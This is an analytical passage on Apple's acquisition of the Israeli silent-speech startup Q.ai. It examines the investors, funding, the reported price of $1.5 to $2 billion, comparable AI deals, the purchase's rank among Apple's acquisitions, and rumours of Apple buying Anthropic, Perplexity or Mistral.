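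Kleiner Perkins, one of Silicon Valley's oldest venture firms, led the Series A, according to its partner Mamoon Hamid. Shochat jointly credits Hamid and Nabeel Hyatt of Spark Capital. Hamid published part of Kleiner's memo arguing for the investment, which describes a growing opportunity for an input device that "taps into our thoughts" and could carry more information between people and computers than any existing interface. Q.ai's patents describe a more modest technology that detects the skin movements of someone mouthing words. Kleiner was evidently betting on a much larger market than better earphones. Hamid did not disclose how much the firm invested or earned.

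Less is public about the other three. Spark Capital, founded in 2005, has $8.7 billion in committed funds and lists Hyatt as a venture partner. It has no known public statement on the sale. Matter Venture Partners was a new firm when it invested. According to TechCrunch's *Matter Venture Partners raises $300M first fund to invest in ‘hard tech'*, Wen Hsieh and Haomiao Huang left Kleiner Perkins in 2023 to start it, with backing from Kleiner and the chipmaker TSMC. Hsieh had earlier invested in LuxVue, a screen technology company that Apple also bought. Matter has no known statement on Q.ai either.

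Calcalist lists Exor, the holding company of Italy's Agnelli family, among the investors in Q.ai's January 2023 funding. Exor told analysts in 2025 that an outside manager now ran Exor Ventures, its startup portfolio. When Exor (2026) published its annual results in March, chief executive John Elkann named four holdings that it had agreed to sell for about €2 billion in total. Q.ai was not among them, but a small stake in a startup would hardly have merited a mention beside sales of that size.

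### How much Q.ai had raised

Press reports give two totals for Q.ai's funding, $24.5 million in January 2023 and a later estimate of about $100 million. Globes cites PitchBook as putting the 2023 round at $25 million, at a valuation of $53.4 million. Nobody has published when the other $75 million was raised or at what valuation.

The databases' records of Q.ai's funding seem incomplete. PitchBook shows a single round, in 2023, although GV took part in two. Finder's *Q (CUE)*, an entry in a startup database, also shows one round of $24.5 million but dates it to June 2022 and calls it a seed round. That date seems inconsistent with the entry's list of eight participants, which includes Matter, a firm founded only in 2023. Finder has probably merged the two early rounds. Other outlets list Gradient and Samsung Next as investors, but Finder and Calcalist don't, so those two may have joined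 in a later round that the databases don't show.

This also casts doubt on PitchBook's figure that investors bought 45.8% of the company. Globes apparently used that figure to estimate some $1 billion for the founders and staff. Dividing $24.5 million by $53.4 million gives almost exactly 45.8%, so the percentage probably describes one funding round and not final holdings. If Q.ai issued more shares to later investors, the founders and staff owned less than the remaining 54.2%.

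Suppose, for example, that Q.ai raised the missing $75 million at a valuation of $300 million, including the new money. The new investors would have owned a quarter of the company, and everyone else's share would have shrunk by a quarter. The founders and staff would then have held about 41%, worth $650 million at Reuters' price, rather than the $867 million that PitchBook's figures imply.

CTech estimated that investors made roughly ten times their money, "and possibly more". It derived this from the $100 million in funding and a price of $1 billion to $2 billion, apparently without allowing for the fact that investors receive only the part of the price that matches their stake. In the same example, they would own 59% of the company and receive about $950 million at Reuters' price. That is nine and a half times what they put in on average, so CTech's figure is plausible, but the early investors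 would make about 22 times their money and the later ones about five.

### How the proceeds reach investors, founders and staff

Venture investors usually hold preferred shares with a liquidation preference, which entitles them to be paid before the founders and staff, who mostly hold common shares or options. In its simplest form, the preference lets an investor either take back the original investment or convert to common shares and take a percentage of the proceeds. An investor who had paid $10 million for 10% of a startup would take the $10 million if the startup sold for $60 million, because 10% of that price is only $6 million. If it sold for $1.6 billion, the investor would convert and receive $160 million.

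Q.ai's contracts with its investors are private, but ordinary liquidation preferences would have made little difference at these prices. Even if investors had put in $100 million, that would have been only 5% to 7% of the reported price. Holders of "participating" preferred shares get their investment back and also share in what is left. With $100 million of those shares and a price of $1.6 billion, a founder with 10% of the company would receive $150 million, compared with $160 million if the shares were non-participating.

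Liquidation preferences matter more when a company has raised a lot relative to its sale price. When Maizels and his partners sold PrimeSense to Apple, Silver Lake Partners and other investors took most of the $350 million, according to Globes. Preferences could explain that, but so could large shareholdings.

Employees usually hold options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price and keep the difference when the company is sold. They earn the options gradually, and a buyer often replaces the unearned ones with its own shares, which employees receive only if they stay. Globes' *Father and son founders to rake in $200m from Classiq sale* (2026) reports that the 150 employees of Classiq, an Israeli quantum computing company, held options equal to 15% to 20% of its equity, worth up to $450 million in the sale. The percentage held by Q.ai's employees is not public, but the same range would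 be worth $240 million to $320 million at Reuters' price, or an average of $2.4 million to $3.2 million per employee.

Globes expected each founder to receive hundreds of millions of dollars, which fits PitchBook's figures. If staff held 15% to 20% and the three founders split the rest of the 54.2% equally, each would get about $180 million to $210 million at a price of $1.6 billion. Funding that PitchBook missed would lower those amounts, and the founders may well have held unequal shares.

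The next table shows what each reported price means for a holder of 10%, before preferences and taxes, along with some other measures.

| Reported price | Value of a 10% share | Multiple of the 2023 valuation | Price per employee, 100 staff | Price per employee, 263 staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion | $150 million | 28 | $15 million | $5.7 million |
| $1.6 billion | $160 million | 30 | $16 million | $6.1 million |
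| $2 billion | $200 million | 37 | $20 million | $7.6 million |

The difference between the Reuters and Financial Times figures is worth up to $40 million to someone with a 10% share, but only if the whole amount was for the shares. If $300 million of a $1.9 billion headline price was retention pay, that part would go to the people who moved to Apple, and an outside investor's 10% share would be worth $160 million, the same as at Reuters' price.

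### The price per employee

The last column of the table uses Finder's count of 263 employees, which is close to Globes' 270. Reuters' figure of 100 has better support, since CTech and SiliconANGLE (2026) give about the same number. The higher counts might include former or part-time workers, though neither source explains its count.

Q.ai had 100 employees, so the price was $16 million per employee at Reuters' figure of $1.6 billion, or $20 million at $2 billion. People in the industry use this measure because it is easy to calculate and because buyers of AI startups often want the staff most. But it is a poor guide to what Apple paid for the staff, because Apple also acquired patents, software, prototypes and several years of research results, which it would keep even if every employee resigned. If these assets accounted for half of a $1.6 billion price, Apple would have paid $8 million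 per employee.

The average price per employee also doesn't show which employees Apple valued most. Apple may have cared much more about the founders and a dozen specialists in optics and machine learning than about the rest. The average also makes any small team look expensive, since the technology costs the same however few people built it.

### Comparable AI deals of 2025 and 2026

Apple paid less per person for Q.ai than buyers paid in several other AI deals from the same period. The closest in purpose is OpenAI's purchase of io, a startup that Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief, co-founded to make AI devices. Waters (2025), in *OpenAI to Acquire Io, Plans Consumer AI Hardware Push*, put the price at nearly $6.5 billion in shares for a team of about 55 people, or about $118 million per person. The team included former Apple employees who had worked on the iPhone, iPad and MacBook.

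But OpenAI already owned 23% of io and gave about $5 billion in shares for the rest, according to ChannelNews' *OpenAI Acquires Jony Ive’s AI Hardware Startup in $6.5 Billion Deal*. That lowers the new spending to about $91 million per person. OpenAI was a private company, so the value of those shares depended on what investors had last agreed to pay for them. The deal also secured Ive's design work across OpenAI, which may have been worth more to the company than anything io had built.

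Google's deal with Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, was an acqui-hire, a deal made mainly to hire a startup's staff. In July 2025 Google agreed to pay $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology and hired its chief executive and other key people, but did not buy the company. Three days later another AI firm, Cognition, announced that it had bought the rest of Windsurf, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*. OpenAI had earlier agreed to buy all of Windsurf for $3 billion, but that deal fell through, partly because Microsoft would have gained access to Windsurf's intellectual property.

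Temkin (2025), in *More details emerge on how Windsurf's VCs and founders got paid*, cited people familiar with Google's Windsurf deal, who said that investors received $1.2 billion. The other $1.2 billion was compensation for about 40 employees who moved to Google, with a substantial part going to the two co-founders. The headline price was therefore about $60 million per person hired, but half of it was pay. A similar split could reconcile the different figures for Q.ai, though Apple is not known to have agreed to one.

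An acqui-hire can also leave some of a startup's employees worse off than others. Walker (2025) explained in *Did Windsurf Employees Get Screwed by the Google Deal* that the startup distributes the licence fee to its shareholders as a dividend, and warned that ordinary employees might miss out. Q.ai's employees were probably safer, since Apple bought the company and was to take on all of them.

Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio in April 2026 resembles the Q.ai deal in that neither startup had a known product or revenue. Coefficient was about eight months old and developed AI for biology research. The Next Web's *Anthropic just paid $400 million for a startup* put the price at just over $400 million in shares for fewer than 10 people, or more than $40 million each. This price is better documented than Q.ai's because it appears in a letter that Dimension, a venture firm that owned half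 of Coefficient, sent to its own investors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reportedly acquires medical AI startup Coefficient Bio for $400M+* (2026). A similar letter from one of Q.ai's backers would probably settle what Apple paid.

Meta's purchase of Manus, a Singapore-based startup that makes AI agents, is a weaker comparison despite a similar price, because Manus already had paying customers. Caixin Global's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) reported that Meta completed the deal in late December 2025 at a value of around $2 billion. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that Manus's annualized revenue was then $127 million, so Meta paid about 16 times annual revenue. Q.ai had no revenue, so the same ratio can't be calculated for it. In April 2026, China ordered Meta to undo the purchase, and by September Manus was operating independently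 again under its founders, according to Caixin Global's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After Meta Deal Collapses* (2026).

| Deal | Reported price | People | Price per person | State of the business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple and Q.ai | $1.5 billion to $2 billion | about 100 | $15 million to $20 million | no product or sales |
| OpenAI and io | nearly $6.5 billion, in shares | about 55 | $118 million | about a year old, developing devices |
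| Google and Windsurf | $2.4 billion, half of it pay | about 40 hired | $60 million | product with users |
| Anthropic and Coefficient Bio | just over $400 million, in shares | fewer than 10 | more than $40 million | no known product or revenue |

These deals attracted attention partly because the prices were so high, so they are not a fair sample of the market. Talks between the chipmaker Nvidia and the Israeli startup AI21 Labs suggest a lower rate. CTech calculated that Nvidia would pay roughly $10 million to $15 million for each of AI21's 200 or so employees, just below the range for Q.ai. Calcalist's *Nebius in talks to acquire AI21 after Nvidia deal falls through* reported that the talks, at a valuation of $2 billion to $3 billion, had ended without a deal.

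Whether a company succeeds in buying a startup for its staff can also depend on their willingness to move. Anthropic's planned $6 billion purchase of Decart, another Israeli AI startup, collapsed in September 2026. Globes' *Due diligence and move to US derailed Decart acquisition* (2026) attributed this partly to Anthropic's insistence that the founders and leading staff move from Tel Aviv to the United States.

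### Did Apple overpay?

The best evidence that Apple overpaid is Q.ai's failed attempt to raise money. Globes reported that the founders sought $200 million, investors turned them down because the company had no sales, and the company only then hired an investment house to find a buyer. CTech's milder account is that Q.ai had explored raising more capital before the sale. A company in that position would normally have little bargaining power, and Globes mentions no rival bidder. Yet Apple paid around 30 times what Q.ai was valued at three years earlier, if PitchBook's figure is right.

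Apple also bought the technology before the public could try it. New ways of controlling devices often fail once people use them, so a buyer who pays early can lose a lot. Humane, which made the AI Pin, an AI device, reportedly sought $1 billion and then sold to HP for $116 million, less than an eighth of that price, according to Engadget's *OpenAI buys Jony Ive's design startup for $6.5 billion*.

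The higher prices per person in other deals don't show that Apple's price was reasonable, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may have overpaid too. OpenAI and Anthropic also paid in their own shares, whose value had risen with enthusiasm for AI, while Apple most likely paid mainly in cash. IsraelValley's *Pourquoi Apple a racheté l'israélien Q.ai pour un prix délirant?* (2026) called the price "délirant", or crazy, in its headline.

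However, Q.ai's technology could be worth far more to Apple than to a venture investor. An investor would have had to fund years of development and then find a manufacturer willing to put the sensors into a popular product. Apple already makes earphones, headsets and phones, and can design the hardware around the technology. The failed funding round therefore shows that Q.ai was a risky independent business, but is much weaker evidence of what it was worth to Apple.

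Apple might also have needed years to develop an equivalent. SiliconANGLE notes that Meta took several years to develop the Neural Band, the wristband that controls its smart glasses. UploadVR argued that silent speech could be crucial for augmented-reality glasses, which have no keyboard and which people will often wear where they don't want to talk aloud. CTech pointed out that people in the industry also considered PrimeSense expensive at first but later saw it as a bargain. One earlier success is weak evidence, but Apple had worked with Maizels for years and could judge him better than most buyers can judge a founder.

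Apple's wealth is a weaker defence of the price, because being able to afford $2 billion easily does not make Q.ai worth that much. A better test is how many devices eventually use the technology. At Reuters' price, the purchase would cost $8 per device if Apple put the technology into 200 million earphones and glasses, which is easy to justify for a feature that helps sell them. If it reached only five million headsets, it would cost $320 each, and Apple would almost certainly have overpaid.

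## Is Q.ai Apple's second-largest acquisition after Beats?

Q.ai is Apple's second-largest acquisition at all three of the main press figures for its price, behind Beats, the headphone and music company that Apple bought for $3 billion in 2014. The next most expensive is Intel's smartphone modem unit, at $1 billion. MacRumors' *Apple Makes Its Second-Biggest Acquisition Ever* ranked Q.ai second using the Financial Times' figure of close to $2 billion, and Calcalist also ranked it second, with an estimate of $1.5 billion. Relative to Apple's revenue, though, Q.ai was a small purchase, and several cheaper deals were larger by that measure when Apple made them.

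### Apple's largest known purchases

The table lists eight of Apple's largest known purchases in order of price. "Press" marks a figure that comes from news reports and that Apple never confirmed.

| Purchase | Year | Price | Who gave the price | What Apple got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats | 2014 | $3 billion | Apple | headphones, speakers, a music streaming service and the two founders |
| Q.ai | 2026 | $1.5 billion to $2 billion | Press | about 100 staff and unreleased silent speech technology |
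| Most of Intel's smartphone modem business | 2019 | $1 billion | Apple | about 2,200 staff, patents, equipment and leases |
| Part of Dialog Semiconductor | 2018 | $600 million, half of it prepayment for chips | Dialog | over 300 staff, offices and a technology licence |
| Anobit | 2011 | about $500 million | Press | technology for flash memory |
| NeXT | 1997 | $404 million | Apple | the operating system that became Mac OS X, and Steve Jobs |
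| Shazam | 2018 | about $400 million | Press | an app that identifies songs |
| PrimeSense | 2013 | about $350 million | Press | 3D sensing technology |

To rank second, Q.ai had to cost more than Intel's smartphone modem business. Apple (2019) valued that purchase at $1 billion and said that about 2,200 Intel employees would join. Intel's patents would bring Apple's total in wireless technology to more than 17,000. Intel kept the right to develop modems for other uses, such as PCs and self-driving cars, and later announced that it had completed the sale. The two deals are close in price, but Apple paid about $455,000 per employee for Intel's unit and at least $15 million per employee for Q.ai. Intel's unit was a large engineering organization that Apple needed to make its own modems, the standard components that connect phones to mobile networks.

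The table overstates the size of the Dialog deal. Dialog designed the chips that manage power in iPhones, and Apple wanted to control that technology. Dialog Semiconductor (2018) announced that Apple would pay $300 million in cash for staff, assets and a technology licence, and another $300 million in advance for products that Dialog would deliver over three years. Because the advance was for products, $300 million is the better figure for ranking the deal as an acquisition, and it puts Dialog last of the eight. New Electronics' *Dialog closes strategic partnership and technology licensing deal with Apple* reported the same split when the deal closed.

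These terms are public because Dialog was listed on the German stock market and Apple was by far its largest customer. Reuters' *Apple gets critical iPhone technology in $600 million Dialog deal* (2018) reported that Dialog expected Apple to account for about three-quarters of its sales that year. The deal was therefore vital to Dialog's investors, though it hardly mattered to Apple's, and European market rules required Dialog to announce it. Q.ai had no such duty because it was a private company.

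Anobit's price is the most doubtful in the table. Press estimates of what Apple paid for the company, an Israeli startup like Q.ai, go up to $500 million. But Apple's cash flow statement shows that it spent only $350 million, net of the cash it acquired, on all its business acquisitions in fiscal 2012, the year that includes the Anobit deal. Either the estimate was too high or it included money that Apple recorded elsewhere, such as retention pay. The reported prices for Q.ai also exceed the cash payment shown in Apple's accounts for the quarter.

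The table leaves out minority stakes, the largest of which is Apple's $1 billion investment in the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi Chuxing in 2016. That investment did not give Apple control of Didi, and the price of a small part of a company is not comparable with the price of a whole one. Including Didi would not change Q.ai's rank if Apple paid at least Calcalist's figure of $1.5 billion for Q.ai, because $1 billion in 2016 is equivalent to about $1.34 billion in 2026.

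Q.ai would rank third if Apple's spending on Nortel's patents counted as an acquisition. In 2011 Apple contributed about $2.6 billion, more than any reported price for Q.ai, to a consortium that bought the patents of Nortel, a bankrupt Canadian telecoms company. Lists of acquisitions normally, and reasonably, omit this deal because Apple got patents without a business or staff and shared the purchase with other companies.

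### How secure is second place?

Q.ai cannot plausibly be Apple's largest acquisition. Even if Apple paid $2 billion for Q.ai and none of that was retention pay, the price would be $600 million less than Apple paid for Beats, excluding retention pay.

Q.ai would lose second place to Intel's modem business only if the press reports were far too high. Its true price would have to be below $1 billion, a third less than Calcalist's estimate. At $1 billion, the bottom of CTech's widest range, the two deals would tie.

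Q.ai still ranks second after adjusting for inflation, though by a smaller margin. The $1 billion that Apple agreed to pay Intel in 2019 is worth about $1.26 billion in 2026 dollars, about $240 million less than the $1.5 billion price of Q.ai. The adjustment has more effect lower in the ranking, where NeXT's price doubles to about $810 million and moves it from sixth place to fourth.

Q.ai's second place is less certain if only cash paid at closing counts. Apple's accounts suggest that it paid between $0.8 billion and $1.4 billion in cash for Q.ai at closing, and the low end is less than Intel's $1 billion. However, this compares part of Q.ai's price with the full value Apple announced for the Intel deal. Excluding retention pay could also put Q.ai below Intel, but only if it made up more than $600 million of the $1.6 billion price reported by Reuters, and nobody has reported anything like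 that.

A more serious objection is that Apple keeps most of its purchases quiet, so an unknown one could in principle have cost more than Q.ai. Tim Cook said in 2019 that Apple bought a company every two to three weeks on average, and in 2021 he told shareholders that it had bought nearly 100 in six years. Fewer than a third of the roughly 140 publicly known purchases have a published price. MacRumors' *Apple Acquired 20 Companies Across 2014, 7 In Fiscal Fourth Quarter* (2014) noted that many of that year's purchases were still unidentified.

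Apple's accounts make it very unlikely that an undisclosed acquisition was larger than Q.ai. In fiscal 2014, Apple spent $957 million in cash on business acquisitions other than Beats. Press estimates for four of them, PrimeSense, the social media analytics firm Topsy, the personal assistant app Cue and the radio app Swell, add up to about $630 million. That leaves around $330 million for the other 15 or so companies, an average of about $22 million. These figures are rough because the press estimates may be wrong, but most of the purchases Apple doesn't discuss are evidently small.

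The same check works for other years. Apple spent $496 million on business acquisitions in fiscal 2013. Between fiscal 2015 and fiscal 2022, its annual total exceeded $1 billion only in fiscal 2020, when it spent about $1.5 billion and completed the Intel purchase. After fiscal 2022, Apple included acquisitions in its "Other" investing line, which came to about $1.3 billion in each of fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2024. A secret purchase of $1.5 billion in cash would not fit in any of these years unless large receipts offset it. Apple could have paid in shares, but it has little reason to do that when it spends tens of billions of dollars a year buying back its own stock.

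No later deal has displaced Q.ai from second place. In October, Constantin (2026), in *Apple moves its deal team back under the CFO after seven years*, still described Beats as Apple's largest acquisition and put Q.ai at about $2 billion. Apple kept buying AI startups, and Mendes (2026), in *Apple acqui-hires AI startup founded by former NotebookLM developers*, counted the Huxe deal as at least the fourth AI-related deal disclosed that year. None of those after Q.ai has a known price near Q.ai's.

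### The Beats deal

Beats is the best comparison for Q.ai's price because Apple published both the total and its breakdown. On May 28, 2014, Apple (2014) announced that it would pay $3 billion, with a purchase price of about $2.6 billion and about $400 million that would "vest over time". Payments that vest become the recipient's property later, usually after a period of work, so the $3 billion commonly quoted for Beats includes retention pay.

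In the Beats deal, Apple bought both Beats Electronics, which made headphones, earphones, speakers and audio software, and Beats Music, which ran a subscription streaming service. Jimmy Iovine, the chairman of the record company Interscope Geffen A&M, and the rapper and producer Dr. Dre formally established Beats in 2008, and both joined Apple. Apple described Beats as the market leader in premium headphones. Neither Apple's announcement nor its later accounting note gives Beats's revenue or number of employees, so Apple's own figures aren't enough to calculate the price per employee or the price as a multiple of sales.

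Apple completed the purchase on July 31, 2014. Apple's *Note 4*, the part of its annual accounts that covers acquisitions, gives the details:

- The consideration was $2.6 billion, mostly in cash.
- Apple repaid $295 million that Beats owed to outside lenders.
- It issued about 5.1 million restricted shares, worth about $485 million, to some of Beats's former owners. Most of these, worth about $417 million, would vest only if the recipients went on working for Apple.
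- It assigned $2.2 billion of the price to goodwill and $636 million to intangible assets, less $258 million of net liabilities that it took over.

The "approximately $400 million" in the announcement is the $417 million in vesting shares. Adding it to the consideration gives the $3 billion headline price. That total excludes the debt, which Apple also had to fund. Apple's cash flow statement for fiscal 2014 shows $3,765 million spent on business acquisitions. Subtracting the $957 million for other companies leaves about $2.8 billion for Beats, around $200 million more than the consideration, even though Apple paid a little of the consideration in shares. The repaid debt probably explains the difference.

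The Beats figures show that including or excluding retention pay can produce a gap like the one between the press reports on Q.ai. Retention pay made up about 13% of the announced total for Beats. If Apple had split a $1.9 billion headline price for Q.ai in the same proportions, the consideration would have been about $1.65 billion, close to Reuters' figure, and retention pay about $250 million.

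However, the pattern does not fit Apple's 2026 accounts perfectly. Apple paid nearly all of the Beats consideration in cash at closing. Paying $1.65 billion for Q.ai the same way would have required about $220 million more than the total net outflow on the "Other" investing line in the March quarter. Beats is also a single deal with famous founders, which makes it weak evidence for how Apple treated 100 engineers twelve years later.

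Beats also had headphones in the shops and a streaming service with subscribers when Apple bought it, while Q.ai had not released a product. Apple could judge Beats by what customers were already buying, and it had an urgent commercial reason to want the streaming service. NPR's *Apple buys Dr. Dre's Beats Electronics for $3 billion* (2014) quoted the Associated Press, which reported that American sales of downloaded songs, a market Apple's iTunes store had dominated for a decade, slipped 1% in 2013 to $2.8 billion, while streaming revenue rose 39% to $1.4 billion. Beats Music gave Apple a working service to build on, and Apple launched Apple Music in 2015. Apple also kept the Beats brand and was still releasing new Beats earphones in March 2026.

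Yet even with Beats, about 85% of the price was goodwill, the part that accountants cannot assign to separately identifiable assets. Cook, quoted by NPR, said that Iovine and Dr. Dre had "a very rare set of skills." Apple was willing to pay a lot for people and expected benefits in 2014, so Q.ai was not a complete break with its past. But Beats also came with a profitable line of headphones, which Apple would still have owned if it had been wrong about Iovine and Dr. Dre. If it is wrong about silent speech, it will have some patents and a team of specialists to reassign.

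### How large the purchases were for Apple

Apple has grown so much that the same price is a smaller share of its revenue now than in earlier decades. Apple reported revenue of $479 billion for fiscal 2026, more than two and a half times the $182.8 billion of fiscal 2014 and about 68 times the $7.1 billion of fiscal 1997. The next table adjusts each price for inflation and compares it with Apple's revenue in the fiscal year of the purchase. The price for Dialog excludes the prepayment for chips.

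| Purchase | Price in 2026 dollars | Apple's revenue that fiscal year | Original price as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeXT | $810 million | $7.1 billion (1997) | 5.7% |
| Beats | $4.1 billion | $182.8 billion (2014) | 1.6% |
| Q.ai | $1.5 billion to $2 billion | $479 billion (2026) | 0.31% to 0.42% |
| Intel's modem business | $1.26 billion | $274.5 billion (2020) | 0.36% |
| Anobit | $720 million | $156.5 billion (2012) | 0.32% |
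| PrimeSense | $480 million | $182.8 billion (2014) | 0.19% |
| Shazam | $510 million | $265.6 billion (2018) | 0.15% |
| Dialog | $380 million | $260.2 billion (2019) | 0.12% |

NeXT was Apple's largest acquisition by far as a share of revenue, and Beats was second. Q.ai's rank depends on which reported price is correct. At $2 billion, or 0.42% of revenue, it is third. At the $1.6 billion reported by Reuters, or 0.33%, it ranks behind Intel's modem business, which it would pass at about $1.75 billion. At $1.5 billion, it also ranks just behind Anobit if Anobit cost $500 million, though Apple's accounts make that figure doubtful.

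Even third place overstates Q.ai's rank, because the table includes only purchases with high prices. Some cheaper deals took a larger share of Apple's revenue when the company was smaller. Apple paid about $66 million in 2001 for PowerSchool, which made software for schools, or about 1.2% of that year's sales. P.A. Semi, the chip designer whose engineers helped Apple start making its own processors, cost about $278 million in 2008, or a little under 1%. Power Computing, a maker of Macintosh clones, cost about $110 million in 1997, or roughly 1.6%. All three rank above Q.ai, which puts it outside the top five.

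Apple took about three weeks to bring in revenue equal to the price of NeXT, six days for Beats and between one and two days for Q.ai. In fiscal 2026, Apple would have had to spend about $27 billion to match the NeXT purchase as a share of revenue, and almost $8 billion to match Beats.

NeXT mattered to Apple far more than you would expect from its price. Jobs had founded it after leaving Apple in 1985. When Apple bought it, Apple was losing money and had failed to produce a modern replacement for the Macintosh operating system. NeXT's software became the basis of Mac OS X and later of the iPhone's operating system, and Jobs later became Apple's chief executive. If the purchase had gone wrong, Apple might not have survived. By contrast, Apple could lose everything it spent on Q.ai without visibly affecting a year's results.

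When GV called Q.ai Apple's second-largest acquisition, it was almost certainly comparing prices in dollars, which is what people normally mean by the size of a deal. The dollar ranking also shows how much Apple was willing to pay for technology that customers had never tried. Comparing prices with revenue is more useful for judging how much risk Apple took, and Q.ai was a modest risk for a company of Apple's size.

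### What the PrimeSense purchase says about Q.ai

PrimeSense, Maizels's earlier company, was one of the cheapest of the eight purchases but has influenced Apple's products more than most. Apple bought it in November 2013 for a price usually estimated at $350 million, though some lists give $360 million. The fingerprint-sensor maker AuthenTec had cost about the same a year earlier. PrimeSense's sensors measured depth with structured light. A projector cast a pattern of infrared light on a scene, a camera recorded how objects distorted it, and a processor used the distortion to calculate the objects' shapes.

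PrimeSense's technology had already reached a mass market when Apple bought the company. IsraelValley notes that Microsoft had used it in the first Kinect, an accessory that let people play Xbox games by moving their bodies. Apple used it for a different purpose. Face ID, which unlocks an iPhone by recognizing the owner's face, first appeared on the iPhone X in 2017. Calcalist credits the PrimeSense purchase with eventually helping Apple move away from fingerprint sensors.

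It is less clear how much of Face ID came from PrimeSense. A 2018 Reuters article on Dialog called PrimeSense the "Face ID creator". MacRumors wrote more cautiously that Apple used PrimeSense's technology to develop Face ID, and IsraelValley wrote that PrimeSense supplied part of the hardware and software foundations. The cautious versions are more believable. A game accessory that sits under a television is very different from a sensor that fits at the top of a phone and is secure enough to approve payments, and Apple had four years to develop one into the other.

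This history helps explain the Q.ai purchase. Apple knew from experience that Maizels could build an optical sensor that Apple could turn into an important feature. Face ID and the method in Q.ai's patents also both use light to read a face. Apple already has experience manufacturing small infrared projectors and cameras for faces, which could make Q.ai's method cheaper for Apple to adopt than for another buyer.

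Face ID arrived about four years after Apple bought PrimeSense. If Q.ai's technology takes as long, the first product using it would arrive around early 2030. It could come sooner if Apple only wants microphones that work better in noisy places, or later if Apple wants people to control glasses by mouthing words.

PrimeSense is much weaker evidence that Q.ai's technology will succeed. Structured light had already worked in millions of living rooms through Kinect, while Q.ai has published no comparable test. People also remember PrimeSense because it turned out well. Someone looking for precedents could also choose Quattro Wireless, a mobile advertising company that Apple bought for about $275 million in 2010 and used to build iAd, an advertising service it shut down in 2016.

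The success of PrimeSense doesn't justify the higher price either. Apple paid between four and six times as much for Q.ai as for PrimeSense, or between three and four times as much after inflation. As a share of Apple's revenue, the price was only about twice as high. If silent speech becomes as common on Apple's devices as Face ID, nobody will worry about that difference, but when Apple bought Q.ai, no one outside the company could tell whether that would happen.

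## Why did Apple buy Q.ai and not a large AI developer such as Anthropic?

Apple has never explained the choice, and it probably did not see the two as alternatives. It needed a powerful language model for Siri, and Google was willing to license one for a reported $1 billion a year. Q.ai offered a new way of controlling devices, which would be worth most to Apple if competitors could not use it. There is no known report that Apple ever bid for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, though the press did report licensing talks between the two companies.

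### The rumors about Anthropic, Perplexity and Mistral

Speculation that Apple would make a big AI acquisition peaked in the summer of 2025, when Apple was behind schedule on an improved Siri and its competitors were spending heavily on AI staff. The coverage often did not distinguish between acquisition talks, discussions inside Apple, advice from outsiders, and licensing negotiations.

The idea that Apple might buy Anthropic came from outsiders. The investor and writer M.G. Siegler put the company on a list of possible targets in March 2025. He estimated that it would cost at least $100 billion and called a deal "very, very, very unlikely", since Google owned 14% of Anthropic and Amazon perhaps another 25%. Lacort called the purchase "almost essential" for Apple in *Apple Has a Clear Opportunity to Stay Competitive in the AI Market*. Both were writing about what Apple should do, which is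 not evidence that Apple was considering a purchase.

Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, listed eight possible targets in his newsletter in late June 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Perplexity, Mistral, Thinking Machines Lab, Cohere, Sierra and Databricks. But he dismissed Anthropic and OpenAI as too expensive, according to Siegler's *Whittling Down Apple's Big AI M&A Options*.

On June 30, Gurman reported talks between Apple and Anthropic, citing people familiar with them. Apple had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to train versions of their models that it could test on its own cloud infrastructure, according to Reuters' summary of his story, *Apple weighs using Anthropic or OpenAI to power Siri in major reversal* (2025). The servers would use Apple's own chips, which would give it more control over users' privacy, and Apple had not made a final decision, according to 9to5Mac (2025). Apple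 was negotiating as a potential customer, but the talks became public only ten days after Gurman's first story about a possible purchase of Perplexity, so the two stories were easy to confuse.

Perplexity makes a search engine that answers questions using AI and current web pages. The first report that Apple might buy it was *Apple executives have held internal talks about buying AI startup Perplexity* (Gurman, 2025), published on June 20, 2025. Citing several people with knowledge of the matter, Gurman wrote that Adrian Perica, Apple's head of acquisitions, had discussed the idea with Eddy Cue, who ran Apple's services business, and with senior AI managers. The talks were at an early stage, and Apple had not discussed a bid with Perplexity's management. Perplexity said it knew of no acquisition talks involving it, and Apple declined to comment.

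Apple did talk to Perplexity about other things. In May, Cue had testified at the antitrust trial over Google's search business that Apple was impressed by Perplexity and had "started some discussions with them about what they're doing". Gurman reported that the companies had met several times and that Apple was also considering a partnership that would add Perplexity to Siri and Safari. One obstacle was that Perplexity was close to a similar deal with Samsung, Apple's biggest smartphone competitor.

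The evidence that Apple was interested in Mistral, a Paris company that develops language models, is weaker. Gurman praised the efficiency of its models in his June newsletter, but the passages Siegler quotes do not mention any approach by Apple. By August, several outlets had reported that Apple was seriously considering buying the company. Sophia Chikirou, a member of the French parliament, repeated this when she asked the government what it would do to stop a foreign takeover. Her question, *Préserver Mistral AI*, cites an Indian technology magazine that relied on Bloomberg, so it does not independently confirm the story.

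Better evidence came later that month from The Information, a technology news site. It reported that Apple executives had discussed acquiring Mistral AI and Perplexity, according to MacRumors' *Apple Discussed Buying Mistral AI and Perplexity* (2025). No known report describes talks between Apple and Mistral about a sale.

Apple came closest to acquisition talks with Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Gurman wrote that Apple had met Murati earlier in 2025 to discuss a potential deal, but that the talks never reached an advanced stage.

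| Company | Talks with the company about a deal | Discussion of a purchase inside Apple | Suggested by outsiders | Talks about a licence or partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | none known | none known | yes | yes |
| Perplexity | none known | yes | yes | yes |
| Mistral | none known | yes | yes | none known |
| Thinking Machines Lab | yes, at an early stage | not reported, but likely | yes | none known |

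### What Apple's executives said

Apple's executives reportedly disagreed about large AI purchases. According to MacRumors' summary of The Information's report, Cue was the most vocal supporter, while Craig Federighi, the head of software, was reluctant because he believed Apple could develop the technology itself. Cue had earlier supported buying Netflix and Tesla, but Tim Cook turned down both ideas. The account of Cue's views came from one "person familiar with his thinking", as 9to5Mac noted, so it may reflect how Cue or someone close to him wanted the debate to look.

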